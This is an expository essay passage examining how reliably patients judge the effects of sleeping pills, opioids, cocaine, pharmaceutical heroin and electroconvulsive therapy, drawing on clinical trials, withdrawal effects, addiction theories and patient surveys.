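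People with insomnia judged their sleep more accurately on zopiclone than on placebo. Regular users underestimated it by 102 minutes on placebo and by 17 minutes on the drug. They reported sleeping 114 minutes longer on zopiclone, but only 29 of those minutes were extra sleep, and the other 85 came from underestimating less. A patient who compares the two nights will think the pill added nearly two hours of sleep when it added about half an hour, because the report from the night without the drug is misleading. An *off-state judgement*, meaning one made while a treatment's effect is absent, can evidently be the less reliable one if the illness itself distorts it.

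### Do the pills make people forget being awake?

One explanation for the exaggerated gains is that sleeping pills block memories of lying awake. Someone who lies awake from three to four in the morning but doesn't remember it will count that hour as sleep. This explanation is plausible because doctors use midazolam, a benzodiazepine, to stop patients remembering a colonoscopy. Three of the regular users in the Dutch study took midazolam as their usual sleeping pill.

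Good sleepers judged their sleep almost perfectly on both nights. If zopiclone had simply erased the memory of waking, they should have overestimated their sleep on the drug, because they had plenty of waking to forget. On placebo they were awake for an average of 74 minutes after first falling asleep, about the same as the people with insomnia who rarely took pills. On zopiclone, no group on average overestimated its sleep compared with the recording. Forgetting could still have affected the insomnia groups by cancelling part of their usual underestimate, but the totals can be explained without it.

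Another possibility is that the drugs change whether people feel they are asleep at the time. Mendelson tested this by using a sound to wake people with chronic insomnia at five set points in the night, from five minutes after lights out to the first awakening after dreaming sleep. Asked straight away, they said they had been asleep 26.7% of the time on placebo and 56.5% on triazolam, a benzodiazepine. In another experiment, the figure rose from 30.9% on placebo to 54.7% on zolpidem. It rose only to 40.4% on flurazepam, an older benzodiazepine, and that increase could have been due to chance. In people without insomnia, neither zolpidem nor flurazepam made a significant difference.

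Mendelson asked people as soon as they woke, so forgetting during the rest of the night cannot explain their answers. They also did not have to make an estimate in the morning, and earlier experiments had found no sign that the drugs distorted the sense of time. Some of the difference may have been real, since a person who has taken a sleeping pill is more likely to be asleep five minutes after lights out. But Mendelson's other questions came at fixed points in the recorded sleep, so the results are fairly good evidence that triazolam and zolpidem alter the perception of sleep in people with insomnia. Mendelson did not know whether the effect lasts when people take the pills for months.

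A rival explanation doesn't require the pill to affect judgement. Hermans, Regis and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing sleep-wake survival dynamics in relation to sleep quality*, reanalysed the Dutch recordings from 46 of the 48 participants. Their model assumes that people don't notice short pieces of sleep, and feel that they have fallen asleep only at the start of the first unbroken stretch longer than 30 minutes. Suppose someone falls asleep at midnight, wakes at 12.20, dozes from 12.25 to 12.45 and then sleeps soundly from 12.50. The recording puts the start of sleep at midnight, but the model predicts that the person will say 12.50. If a pill removes the two brief awakenings, the person will say midnight and will seem to have gained 50 minutes of sleep, although the pill added only ten.

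Zopiclone made sleep less broken, and the model predicted much of the improvement in people's estimates of when they fell asleep. Its errors did not differ, on average, between drug and placebo. This suggests that the patients noticed a real change that total minutes of sleep don't capture. But Hermans and colleagues had partly developed the 30-minute rule on the same people, and their model covers only the start of the night. They also accepted that amnesia might make a smaller contribution. In a similar experiment with zolpidem, which they cite, people reached lasting sleep sooner and reported better sleep, but spent no less time awake during the night.

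These studies suggest that sleep really improves, that patients perceive it differently, and that expectation has some effect. They give less support to the idea that patients wake up happy mainly because they have forgotten a bad night, which weakens the comparison with twilight sleep.

A pill that only made people feel they had slept could still help them. Doctors diagnose insomnia from the patient's distress about sleep, as Huedo-Medina and colleagues point out, so a person who sleeps for six hours but feels they slept for only four has a genuine complaint. Relieving that complaint is a benefit, but doctors shouldn't count it as two more hours of sleep, especially when weighing it against the risk of a fall or a car crash.

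Researchers who compare sleeping pills by asking patients how they slept will miss this distinction. *Pharmacological and psychological approaches to insomnia treatment in cardiac patients* describes a 2022 analysis that combined 154 studies, with more than 35,000 people on active treatments. It ranked drugs by patients' ratings of their own sleep, because many of the older studies had no sleep recordings. Such a ranking could favour a drug that improves the perception of sleep over one that adds more sleep.

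### Feeling alert and driving worse

The regular pill users in the Dutch study had taken sleeping pills for an average of seven years, usually every night or nearly so. Thirteen of the 16 took benzodiazepines. They had kept taking the pills even though they still slept badly. On a questionnaire where higher scores mean worse sleep, they averaged 11.9, compared with 12.4 for the people with insomnia who rarely took pills and 2.5 for good sleepers. They may have believed they would sleep even worse without the pills, and the placebo night would have seemed to confirm it.

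The morning after each test night, ten to eleven hours after taking the capsule, participants drove about 100 kilometres on a public highway beside an instructor with dual controls. Researchers measured how much the car's position in the lane varied. After zopiclone, this weaving increased by 1.6 cm in regular users, 2.1 cm in people with insomnia who rarely took pills and 3.6 cm in good sleepers. Researchers had previously found an increase of 2.4 cm in drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Across all 48 participants, zopiclone also made it harder to learn and recall a list of words.

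Regular users nonetheless felt more alert after zopiclone than after placebo, with an average rating of 69 out of 100 compared with 59. The good sleepers felt less alert, expected to drive worse and afterwards correctly thought that they had. Regular users also rated their driving a little lower after zopiclone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A regular user who relied on how alert they felt would have been more willing to drive on the morning after zopiclone, when they drove worse.

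Damaged self-awareness does not explain all of this. The instructors, who had taken nothing, also noticed no significant difference in driving or sleepiness between zopiclone and placebo in any group, although one of them stopped a drive because it had become unsafe. A change of one or two centimetres is hard to see. The regular users may also have felt better on zopiclone because it relieved the effects of three nights without their usual pills, much as relief from withdrawal can be mistaken for a benefit.

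Many patients do notice harm from these drugs. *Do Insomnia Treatments Improve Daytime Function?* cites Holbrook and colleagues' meta-analysis of 45 randomised trials of benzodiazepines for insomnia, with 2,672 patients. The odds of reporting side effects, especially daytime drowsiness, were 1.8 times as high on a benzodiazepine as on placebo. *Self‐Reported Adverse Events in Psychiatric Outpatients Taking Hypnotics* found that patients reported side effects at higher rates than the package inserts listed. Patients seem to notice drowsiness more readily than slightly worse memory or steering, perhaps because drowsiness is unpleasant in itself.

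### After long-term users stop

Someone who takes a benzodiazepine every night can't easily tell whether it still works. If they skip it and sleep badly, they may have lost a real benefit or be going through withdrawal. A tranquilliser taken for anxiety creates the same uncertainty, because stopping it can cause anxiety. The drug might also make the patient worry less about becoming forgetful. The patient can find out by reducing the dose slowly under a doctor's supervision, since stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and reassessing once the withdrawal is over.

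In a trial published in Psychological Medicine in 2003, Curran and colleagues studied people aged 65 or over who had taken benzodiazepine sleeping pills for years, most of them for more than a decade. They randomly assigned the 104 who wanted to stop either to begin cutting down at once or to stay on their usual dose for twelve weeks first. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was in which group. Another 35 who did not want to stop kept taking their pills as usual.

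Six months later, 80% of those who had tried to stop had succeeded. They slept no worse than the people who continued, so if they had taken the pills because they thought they could not sleep without them, most of them were wrong. They also reported no more withdrawal symptoms, and they improved more on several tests of thinking and coordination.

The people who continued chose to do so, and they may have been right about themselves. Someone with severe insomnia or anxiety has more reason to refuse such a trial, so the good results in volunteers don't show that everyone on these drugs would do as well without them. Comparing the two randomised groups avoids this problem, and it showed little difference between people who were cutting down and those still on their full dose.

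## Cocaine, heroin and opioid painkillers

In the summer of 1884 Sigmund Freud, then a 28-year-old hospital doctor in Vienna, published a paper praising cocaine. He had been taking small doses himself, and they left him cheerful and ready for work. The mood felt so close to ordinary good health that he found it hard to believe a drug had caused it. He noticed no craving for more, and he recommended cocaine for several purposes, including weaning people off morphine.

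Freud probably described his own mood accurately. The following year he tested his grip with a dynamometer and found it stronger after cocaine, although he knew when he had taken the drug, and grip strength depends on effort as well as muscle. But he wrongly concluded, from swallowing small doses over a couple of months, that cocaine would not cause craving in other people.

One of those people was his friend Ernst von Fleischl-Marxow, a physiologist who took morphine for the pain left by an amputated thumb. In May 1884 Freud gave him cocaine to replace the morphine, and at first it seemed to work. Within about a year Fleischl-Marxow was taking very large amounts of both drugs and hallucinating insects on his skin. He died in 1891, aged 45. In March 1885 Freud was still telling colleagues that a patient, almost certainly Fleischl-Marxow, had come off morphine without acquiring a cocaine habit.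 Freud had publicly recommended the treatment and wanted his friend to recover, which seem to explain this mistake far better than his own use of cocaine does.

The German company Bayer began selling heroin in 1898 as a cough remedy. According to Baedorf Kassis, in *Ethical Considerations in Research Using the Drug of Addiction as Treatment*, doctors in the early 1900s also prescribed it to people who were dependent on opioids such as morphine. US law restricted heroin in 1914, and by 1919 American doctors risked prosecution for giving it to people with an addiction. Patients who praised heroin for their coughs were probably right, since heroin, like other opioids, suppresses coughing, and everyone else in the house could hear the improvement. But after a week of relief, patients could not know what months of use would do to them.

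### Wanting without liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that separate brain processes produce *wanting*, the drive to get something, and *liking*, the pleasure of having it. They argue that someone with an addiction who crosses town every day for a drug therefore may not enjoy it or get any other good from it.

Their theory began with experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers in the 1980s thought was the source of pleasure. Rats, like babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge a rat's enjoyment from its face as well as from what it chooses to eat. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. In other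 experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder, but they showed no more pleasure in it. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

Repeated use of an addictive drug can make the dopamine system respond more strongly to it, an effect called *sensitisation*. This happens only in some people, and it can last for months or years after they stop. If dopamine drives wanting and not liking, these people will want the drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less. The wanting comes in bursts, mostly when something reminds them of the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't have a cigarette, and start to crave one towards the end.

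Suppose someone's wanting and liking of a drug both start at 5 out of 10, and a year later wanting has risen to 9 and liking has fallen to 3. Anyone who judged the drug by how hard this person worked to get it would think it had become nearly twice as good.

Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which Fischman let cocaine users press either of two buttons to get an injection into a vein. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too small to cause pleasure or any detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons gave placebo and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a tiny dose of morphine they believed was a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo.

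The cocaine users were right that they felt nothing from the dose, but they were mistaken about what they were choosing. A researcher who looked only at their choices would have concluded that the cocaine gave them a benefit, though none of them had noticed one. Whereas behaviour was a useful check on what lobotomy patients said, what people with addictions say can be a check on their behaviour, since many sincerely want to quit a drug they keep taking.

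Not all addiction researchers accept this theory. Koob, Volkow and others think heavy use weakens the dopamine system and dulls pleasure, so that people come to take the drug mainly to escape distress. Some brain scans of addicted people do show fewer dopamine receptors of one type. Robinson and Berridge reply that this may be a consequence of heavy use rather than a cause of addiction. They also think being in a scanner, where nobody expects drugs, may suppress a sensitised response. When researchers let cocaine users prepare the drug with their usual equipment, the dopamine response was stronger. Other researchers explain addiction as a habit, but it is hard to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a purchase by habit alone, because these tasks present new problems every day.

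This dispute makes little difference to how far choices can be trusted. People may pursue a drug because of sensitised wanting, distress or habit, but in each case their persistence does not show whether the drug does them good or harm. Many people use drugs because they enjoy them or feel less anxious, and Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

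### Relief from withdrawal

People who take opioids regularly often find that the same dose has less effect over time, and feel ill if they stop. *Opponent-process theory*, an older account of addiction, explains both. The body responds to the drug with a process that opposes the drug's effects. This process is weak at first, grows with repeated use, and continues for a while after the drug has worn off.

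The same idea can apply to pain. Suppose a patient's pain is 5 out of 10 and an opioid takes 3 points off it. After some months the opposing process adds 3 points, so the pain on the drug is 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, the same as before treatment. If the patient misses a dose, the relief disappears but the opposing process remains, so the pain rises to 5 + 3 = 8. The next pill brings it back down to 5. The patient naturally concludes that the drug lowers their pain by 3 points, although its lasting benefit is 0.

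Let *a* be the drug's immediate relief and *b* the strength of the opposing process. Then:

pain on the drug = 5 − *a* + *b*

pain after a missed dose = 5 + *b*

lasting benefit = *a* − *b*

The difference between the first two lines is always *a*, however large *b* has become. If *b* were 2, the lasting benefit would be 1 point. If *b* were 4, the drug would make the patient's pain 1 point worse than before treatment. In both cases, a missed dose would still suggest a benefit of 3 points.

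The patient's faculties are intact, so this is not strictly evaluator corruption. The pain really is 5 with the pill and 8 without it. But the drug has changed how the patient feels without it, so the most convenient comparison, between taking the pill and skipping it, is misleading. Long-term benzodiazepine users have the same problem when they skip a night. A pain diary from before treatment would reveal the error here, but it would not help a lobotomy patient whose later ratings came from a reduced capacity to worry.

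Nor is 3 always the wrong answer. It depends on what the patient is deciding:

| Decision | Pain without the drug | Benefit of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was worth starting | 5, before treatment | 0 |
| Whether to take today's dose | 8, after a missed dose | 3 |
| Whether to come off slowly | 5, if pain returns to its old level after withdrawal | 0 |

It is reasonable for a patient to take today's pill to avoid a day of pain at 8 out of 10, but that day isn't evidence about the next ten years.

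Relief from withdrawal explains cocaine use less well than opioid use. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which the symptoms of stopping high doses of cocaine were modest and fairly short-lived, with no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days. They also point out that many people relapse months or years after detoxification, which would cure them if they took drugs only to avoid withdrawal. But withdrawal may increase wanting, so missing an opioid dose could mislead a patient about the drug's benefit and strengthen the urge to take it.

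### Opioids for back and joint pain

A randomised trial avoids the missed-dose error because it compares people on opioids with people who are not taking them. In 2018 Krebs, Gravely and colleagues reported such a trial, called SPACE, in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function*. They recruited 240 patients from veterans' clinics in and around Minneapolis. All had had back pain, or arthritis pain in the hip or knee, nearly every day for at least six months. Half took opioids for a year, starting with drugs such as morphine or oxycodone. The other half started with paracetamol or anti-inflammatory drugs and could move on to stronger ones, including tramadol, a weak opioid, as a last resort. In both groups a pharmacist adjusted the drugs to suit each patient.

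After a year, patients rated from 0 to 10 how much pain interfered with their lives. The opioid group averaged 3.4 and the other group 3.3. The strength of their pain averaged 4.0 on opioids and 3.5 on the other drugs, a statistically significant difference but smaller than the one point that the researchers considered important to patients. From a list of 19 symptoms that could be side effects, the opioid group reported an average of 1.8 and the other group 0.9.

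The patients knew which drugs they were taking. Before the trial, 37% of those who went on to receive other drugs would have preferred opioids, compared with 21% of those who received them, so disappointment should have made opioids look better by comparison. If opioids had made people mind their pain less, or rate everything more generously, the opioid group should also have reported less pain. They reported slightly more, so there is no sign that opioids made the ratings more favourable.

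Patients could not tell on their own how they would have done on a different treatment. They needed a score of at least 5 on a similar scale to enter the trial, so both groups had probably improved by the end of the year. A patient in the opioid group could easily have credited the opioid for the improvement, even without ever missing a dose.

Australian doctors prescribe opioids to about 40 to 70% of people who see them with sudden back or neck pain. *Opioid analgesia for acute low back pain and neck pain* (Jones, Day and colleagues, 2023) reports an Australian trial, OPAL, that tested short courses of these drugs. Close to 350 people took either an opioid or a placebo for six weeks, alongside standard care that included advice to stay active (University of Sydney, 2023). Pain did not differ significantly between the groups after six weeks, and the placebo group had slightly less pain after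 a year (The Hospitalist, 2023).

A year after the trial began, however, 20% of the opioid group were at risk of misusing opioids, compared with 10% of the placebo group, according to The Hospitalist. These figures measure risk rather than actual misuse, and Robinson and Berridge cite a figure of under 4% for people who develop problematic use after a doctor prescribes opioids for pain. Still, a short course that did not relieve pain may have left some patients more inclined to take opioids later. We would expect roughly this result if a drug can increase wanting without doing any good, although the trial did not measure wanting.

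Neither trial shows that people who have taken opioids for years are wrong to think the drugs help them. Krebs and colleagues excluded anyone already on long-term opioids, so their results are about starting the drugs. In *A Puzzling Anomaly*, the philosopher Charland (2020) quotes two pain specialists, Ballantyne and Fleisher, who think that dependence on opioids affects judgement and arguably makes rational decisions about the drugs impossible. This seems too strong, because someone who has missed a few doses has excellent evidence that missing a dose hurts, though they lack experience of life some months after coming off slowly. Curran's trial gave older users of sleeping pills that experience. A similar trial in pain patients would need to let them resume opioids if their pain returned and stayed.

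### Can a dependent person agree to take heroin?

Since the 1990s, clinics in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and Canada have tested pharmaceutical heroin as a treatment for long-term heroin users. They offer it mainly to people who have not done well on methadone, an opioid taken by mouth in place of heroin. In most of the trials, patients injected the heroin themselves under supervision at a clinic.

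In 2002 Charland argued that researchers should not presume that people addicted to heroin can give the valid consent that a trial requires. He reasoned that if addiction means compulsive drug-seeking, there is good reason to doubt that addicted people can refuse an offer of the drug they are addicted to. He also thought that severely addicted people often lack the stable values needed to weigh such a choice. He suggested that someone else might decide for them.

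Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in 2006 that a desire for heroin is like other strong appetites, such as those for food and sex, and that we do not usually think such appetites prevent people from choosing. Many users give up without help, often because they become parents, have money troubles or fear arrest. As a precaution, Foddy and Savulescu suggested leaving enough time between the consent interview and the start of the trial for a passing craving to subside.

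A trial in Geneva offers some evidence for their view. Perneger, Giner and colleagues (1998), in *Randomised trial of heroin maintenance programme for addicts*, assigned 24 people who had asked for heroin to a six-month waiting list, during which they could have any other treatment. When their turn came, only nine accepted the heroin. Most of the others were doing well on methadone, and their main reasons for declining were that they were satisfied with their situation or wanted to stop injecting. Charland objects that people who refuse clinic heroin may buy it elsewhere, which is possible but fits poorly with the reasons these people gave.

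Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice*, accepts Charland's conclusion but rejects his argument. Even if users cannot resist heroin, they could still get it on the street, so neither their desire for it nor their fear of withdrawal forces them to join a trial. Withdrawal may not be frightening enough to count as coercion, since some people compare it to a bad flu, and many users go through it on purpose so that a smaller dose will get them high. Henden adds that being unable to refuse something does not make accepting it involuntary. Someone might be literally unable to turn down a prestigious, well-paid job and still take it voluntarily, because they like it so much.

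For Henden, a choice is involuntary if a person makes it because they believe, even falsely, that they have no other acceptable option. Someone who hands over their wallet to a man with a gun acts involuntarily even if the robbery turns out to be a prank. Henden and Bærøe (2014), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, apply this to a long-term user who has three options: join the trial, keep buying on the street, or give up heroin. The user can no longer bear life on the street. After many failed attempts to quit, and perhaps depressed as well, they don't believe they could give up, even if they could. They join the trial because nothing else seems possible. On this account, the refusals in Geneva show that the offer was not attractive enough for people to choose it for its own sake.

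This test seems too strict. A patient with a burst appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, yet surgeons rightly treat the patient's consent as valid. Henden and Bærøe's worry about a false belief is more convincing, because a doctor can address it, for example by offering a serious attempt at detoxification alongside the heroin. They also admit that they have no direct evidence of how users make the decision.

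Henden and Bærøe want researchers to assess each person's capacity to consent individually. Researchers who presumed that no user could consent would leave some people buying heroin on the street when supervised treatment would be safer, and those who presumed that every user could might give heroin to someone who had a fair chance of quitting.

Charland had moved towards a similar position by 2020. He conceded that his call to suspend the presumption of capacity for severely addicted people may have been "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole", and asked instead for individual tests, which take about 15 to 20 minutes. By then, researchers had given such a test to 53 people with substance use disorders and 50 without, and found no significant difference between the groups, but they did not report how severe the disorders were. Charland also thinks one test is not enough, because capacity may change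 over a day of craving, use and withdrawal, and a sudden reminder of the drug could affect it at any point.

Even a patient whose consent was doubtful could judge correctly, six months later, that their life had improved.

### What patients gained in Geneva and Vancouver

The people in the Geneva trial had injected heroin for an average of 12 years and tried treatment eight times. Perneger and colleagues assigned 27 of them to start receiving heroin from the clinic at once, and 25 stayed for the full six months. The clinic also gave them counselling, medical care, help with social and legal problems and, in many cases, a prescribed tranquilliser.

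At the end, 4% of the heroin group (one person, who had never turned up for treatment) used street heroin every day, compared with 48% of those on the waiting list. The heroin group's mental health improved more, and their average income from dealing drugs fell from £1,163 a month to nothing, while the waiting-list group's rose from £1,143 to £1,774. The programme did no more than other treatments to help people find work or improve their physical health. Because so many other services were on offer, the trial could not show how much of the improvement came from the heroin.

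The median dose rose only slightly, from 460 milligrams a day in the first month to 480 in the sixth. Patients might have kept asking for more if their wanting had continued to grow. Several said they still felt craving before an injection but did not mind it, because they knew the next dose would arrive on time.

Participants in the Geneva trial reported all of these results themselves, including the figures on crime, so the trial provides no independent check on what they said. A larger Canadian trial, SALOME, provides a limited one. In *Hydromorphone Compared With Diacetylmorphine for Long-term Opioid Dependence*, Oviedo-Joekes, Guh and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 202 people in Vancouver to inject pharmaceutical heroin or hydromorphone, a licensed opioid painkiller, up to three times a day. Neither patients nor staff knew who was getting which drug, and patients could not reliably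 guess. The table gives averages for the previous month, with symptoms scored on scales from 0 to 40, where higher is worse.

| Measure | Hydromorphone: before, then at six months | Heroin: before, then at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Days using street heroin | 25.2, 5.5 | 25.6, 3.2 |
| Days of illegal activity | 12.8, 3.8 | 15.5, 2.8 |
| Days smoking crack cocaine | 11.3, 7.1 | 9.4, 4.8 |
| Physical symptoms | 11.8, 11.7 | 12.5, 11.7 |
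| Psychological symptoms | 9.2, 9.1 | 9.6, 8.1 |

Patients also reported these figures themselves, but to interviewers who had no say over their treatment, so they had less reason to lie. The researchers also tested urine for impurities that occur in street heroin but not in pharmaceutical heroin. At six months, 21% of the hydromorphone group and 30% of the heroin group tested positive. Everyone had tested positive for street opioids before the trial. If a test picks up heroin from the last day or two, someone who uses on four scattered days a month would test positive about 13 to 27% of the time, so the tests fit the patients' reports fairly well. However, the heroin group reported less street use than the hydromorphone group but had more positive tests. That could be due to chance, since each person gave only one sample at six months.

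*Men's and women's response to treatment and perceptions of outcomes* (Palis, Marchand and colleagues, 2017) reports that 175 of the 191 patients who explained their answers thought the treatment was effective. Their reasons were mostly about life outside the clinic. One woman had housing, ate every day, was back in touch with her family and had "a cat now that I spayed and vaccinated". One man said that "being wired is a full time job" and that he now had time to cycle and to help another participant learn to read better. Few talked about the drug itself, except to say that it stopped withdrawal or craving.

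Some of these claims have better support than others. About a fifth of the patients mentioned committing less crime. The number who reported stealing in the previous month fell from 33 to 11, and the number dealing drugs fell from 90 to 37. The fall in dealing is easy to believe, because nearly nine in ten of those dealing before the trial did so to support their own use, and the clinic had removed that need.

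Better health was the most common reason, given by 41%, but average symptom scores hardly changed. Perhaps patients meant that they were eating and sleeping properly, which a symptom score could easily miss. Some may have improved while others got worse. People who felt better about their lives may also have come to describe their health more favourably. The injections were related to 14 overdoses and 11 seizures during the trial.

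Retention in treatment is weaker evidence here than it would be for most medicines. At six months, nearly 80% of SALOME's patients were coming for injections at least 28 days a month, but people who badly wanted heroin might do that whether or not it was helping them. Their descriptions of their lives deserve more weight, because wanting heroin does not by itself get someone a flat or a cat. Patients also had a reason to praise a clinic they wanted to keep open, but ten said that the treatment had not worked, citing side effects, withdrawal or craving, and eight people left the injections for methadone.

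Patients who are dependent on a drug may still judge it correctly. They can crave it, need it to avoid feeling ill, and still know whether they have been stealing this month. Their dependence is a reason to ask for details that somebody could check, and to find out how similar people do on other treatments.

Every group in SALOME received injections, so its patients' improvement alone cannot show that injections were better than methadone. Two earlier Dutch trials compared a year of heroin plus methadone with a year of methadone alone. *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2003) covers both trials, which included 549 people in six cities who had not benefited enough from methadone. According to *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, 49.7% of those who inhaled heroin responded to treatment, compared with 26.9% on methadone alone.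 In the trial of injected heroin, the figures were 55.5% and 31.2%.

When the heroin stopped, 94 of the 115 people who had responded to it got worse rapidly. They still had methadone, which prevents most opioid withdrawal, and they had been doing badly on methadone before the trial began, like patients in the pain example whose pain was already 8 before the first pill. Their decline is therefore better evidence that heroin had helped them than worsening after a missed dose, which can happen because the person has been taking the drug.

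## Electroconvulsive therapy and psychiatric drugs

People who claim that a patient cannot judge a treatment are often responding to a judgment they disagree with. Both sides make this claim in the dispute over electroconvulsive therapy (ECT). Some clinicians attribute patients' complaints of memory damage to depression, and some critics attribute patients' satisfaction with ECT to brain injury. *An international survey of the relatives and friends of electroconvulsive therapy recipients* (Harrop, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2026) repeats one such suggestion, that people can mistake the mild euphoria of brain trauma for a lasting improvement in mood. People make similar arguments about psychiatric drugs. Some critics think satisfied users are too impaired to notice the harm, while doctors often explain a patient's refusal of a drug as a symptom of the illness.

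In electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), doctors trigger seizures under anaesthetic, usually six to twelve times over several weeks. About a million people a year receive ECT, mostly for depression.

### Complaints of lost memories

ECT can impair both the ability to learn new things and memories of the past. *Cognitive side-effects of electroconvulsive therapy* (Porter, Baune and colleagues, 2020) reviews the evidence on both. New learning gets worse during treatment, but average scores return at least to their starting level within 14 days. The loss of personal memories is greater than normal forgetting and has persisted in studies that followed patients for at least a year.

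*Patients', Carers', and the Public's Perspectives on Electroconvulsive Therapy* (Griffiths and O'Neill-Kerr, 2019) takes a favourable view of ECT but points out that the usual tests measure new learning, while patients complain of losing old memories. A patient could learn a list of words well and still not remember her daughter's wedding. Average scores can also hide harm. Porter and colleagues note that if some patients' scores rise sharply because their depression has lifted, an unchanged average means that other patients' scores have fallen.

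Clinicians who attribute memory complaints to depression have some evidence. In *Cognitive function after electroconvulsive therapy for depression*, patients who recovered from depression rated their memory about as highly as healthy people did one and four months after ECT. Patients who did not recover reported no significant change. *Evaluation of Short Term and Long Term Subjective and Objective Cognitive Outcomes* describes 100 outpatients who complained about their memory both before and after ECT. Their complaints varied with how well the treatment had worked. Their test scores did not significantly worsen, apart from a temporary dip in verbal fluency. But only 19 remained in the study after a year, and the tests did not cover patients' memories of their own lives.

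Patients' expectations may also contribute to their reports of memory loss. Eggleston and Porter (2020), in *Subjective memory impairment after electroconvulsive therapy*, discuss a finding that patients who expected ECT to harm their memory were more likely to say afterwards that it had. They suggest that doctors could reduce such complaints by addressing patients' fears beforehand. That may be true, but a worried patient may also be quicker to notice a real loss.

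How well patients' complaints track memory loss after ECT depends on what they are asked. According to Porter and colleagues, patients' answers to detailed questionnaires about everyday memory problems correlate poorly with test results and often improve along with mood. But when researchers asked patients whether ECT had helped or hurt their memory, the answers did correlate with measured loss of personal memories. A vague feeling that one's memory is bad may therefore well be a symptom of depression, while a specific complaint that ECT caused memory loss seems to be fairly good evidence that it did.

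Andrade (2007), in *Patients and electroconvulsive therapy*, objected to a questionnaire on patients' knowledge of ECT that counted "ECT causes permanent memory loss" as a wrong answer. Patients who had permanently lost memories and said so would have scored as misinformed.

### Who asks, and when

In 2003 Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists was telling patients that more than 80% of people were satisfied with ECT and that memory loss was not clinically important. Rose, Fleischmann and colleagues (2003), in *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy*, reviewed 35 studies of patients' views and concluded that neither statement had a sound basis. The 26 studies run by clinicians were much more likely to report that ECT had helped than the nine that patients ran or helped to run.

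Waite (2013), in *Patients' and carers' perspectives on ECT*, reports that clinicians studying patients' views asked fewer and simpler questions than other researchers, and did so soon after treatment. Studies in which the treating doctor questioned patients in hospital were more likely to report favourable views. A patient in that position may want to please the doctor or get home sooner, and may not yet have relapsed or discovered which memories are missing. Johnstone (1999), in *Adverse Psychological Effects of ECT*, interviewed 20 people who had found ECT upsetting, and few had felt able to tell professionals how strongly they felt.

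Reports of persistent memory loss did not follow this pattern. The rate ranged from 29% to 55%, and Science Blog's *Many patients are not satisfied with electroconvulsive therapy* (2003) reports that it did not seem to depend on who ran the study. If the complaints came mainly from hostility to psychiatry, patient-led studies should have found higher rates. Only seven studies met the reviewers' criteria on memory loss, so this is weak evidence in the patients' favour.

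The low rates of benefit in patient-led studies may also be unreliable, because people can ignore a questionnaire. In one study that Waite describes, researchers posted a patient-designed questionnaire to 108 people six weeks after ECT, and 41% returned it. Of the 43 who said whether they would have ECT again, 19 would, seven possibly would and 17 never would. Of 19 people who had just had their first course, only four said they definitely would. People on a second or third course were more willing, presumably in part because those who hated their first course had not returned for another.

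The best way to avoid bias from non-response is to interview nearly everyone. In *ECT*, Freeman and Kendell (1980) interviewed 166 people who had received electroconvulsive therapy in 1971 or 1976, including 89% of those available from the later year. Most found it helpful and not particularly frightening, but side-effects were frequent, especially memory problems. The same people could evidently approve of the treatment and report its harm. Some patients may have softened their criticism out of politeness because psychiatrists ran the study, but refusals to answer can't explain the result.

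### When psychiatrists and patients disagree

In a placebo-controlled trial of ECT, everyone receives the anaesthetic but only some receive the current. Researchers have run 11 such trials for depression, the last in 1985. The psychologist John Read, a prominent critic of ECT, examined them with two colleagues. According to their paper, *Electroconvulsive Therapy for Depression* (Read, Kirsch and McGrath, 2020), only four of the 11 reported any ratings by patients.

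In two of these trials, psychiatrists saw a benefit that patients did not report. Freeman and colleagues compared the groups in 1978 after two treatments. Three scales completed by clinicians favoured real ECT, but the patients' ratings of their own depression did not differ. The researchers then gave everyone real ECT because they thought withholding it longer would be unethical, so nobody knows whether the patients' ratings would have diverged later. In the Northwick Park trial of 1980, with 31 patients in each group, a psychiatrist's ratings significantly favoured ECT, but the patients' and nurses' ratings did not.

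A defender of ECT could argue that very depressed patients are slow to notice their own recovery, since a psychiatrist can see that someone is moving and speaking faster before that person feels any happier. A later analysis gives this some support. It found that the advantage of real ECT at Northwick Park and in another large trial seemed to be confined to patients with delusions or slowed thinking, who might well struggle to rate themselves. But the nurses at Northwick Park were not depressed and presumably saw more of the patients than the psychiatrist did, which makes it harder to blame the disagreement on the patients' judgement.

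These trials don't show that patients felt no benefit. The Northwick Park researchers did not publish the figures for the nurses' and patients' ratings, so a modest advantage could have gone unnoticed. In a 1981 trial with 22 patients, psychiatrists, nurses and patients all reported that real ECT worked much better, although Read and colleagues doubt that the raters were unaware of who had received it. The researchers in the largest trial, published in 1984, collected patients' ratings but never reported them.

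ECT's defenders rely mainly on pooled trial results. Anderson, replying to the critics, notes that researchers who pooled the placebo-controlled trials found ECT effective. *Efficacy and safety of electroconvulsive therapy* (UK ECT Review Group, 2003), the best-known analysis, combined six trials with 256 patients and found a large advantage over the dummy treatment, nearly ten points on the Hamilton scale of depression. The trials were old and small, and pooling them doesn't correct for poor blinding. Still, ten points is often the difference between severe and mild depression, and that is a large effect to attribute to psychiatrists' hopes for the treatment.

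Patients also report improvement. In a 2023 trial that compared ECT with ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression, patients' ratings of their own symptoms fell by at least half in 41% of those given ECT and 55% of those given ketamine. The trial had no placebo group, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement either treatment caused.

### A survey of 1,144 people

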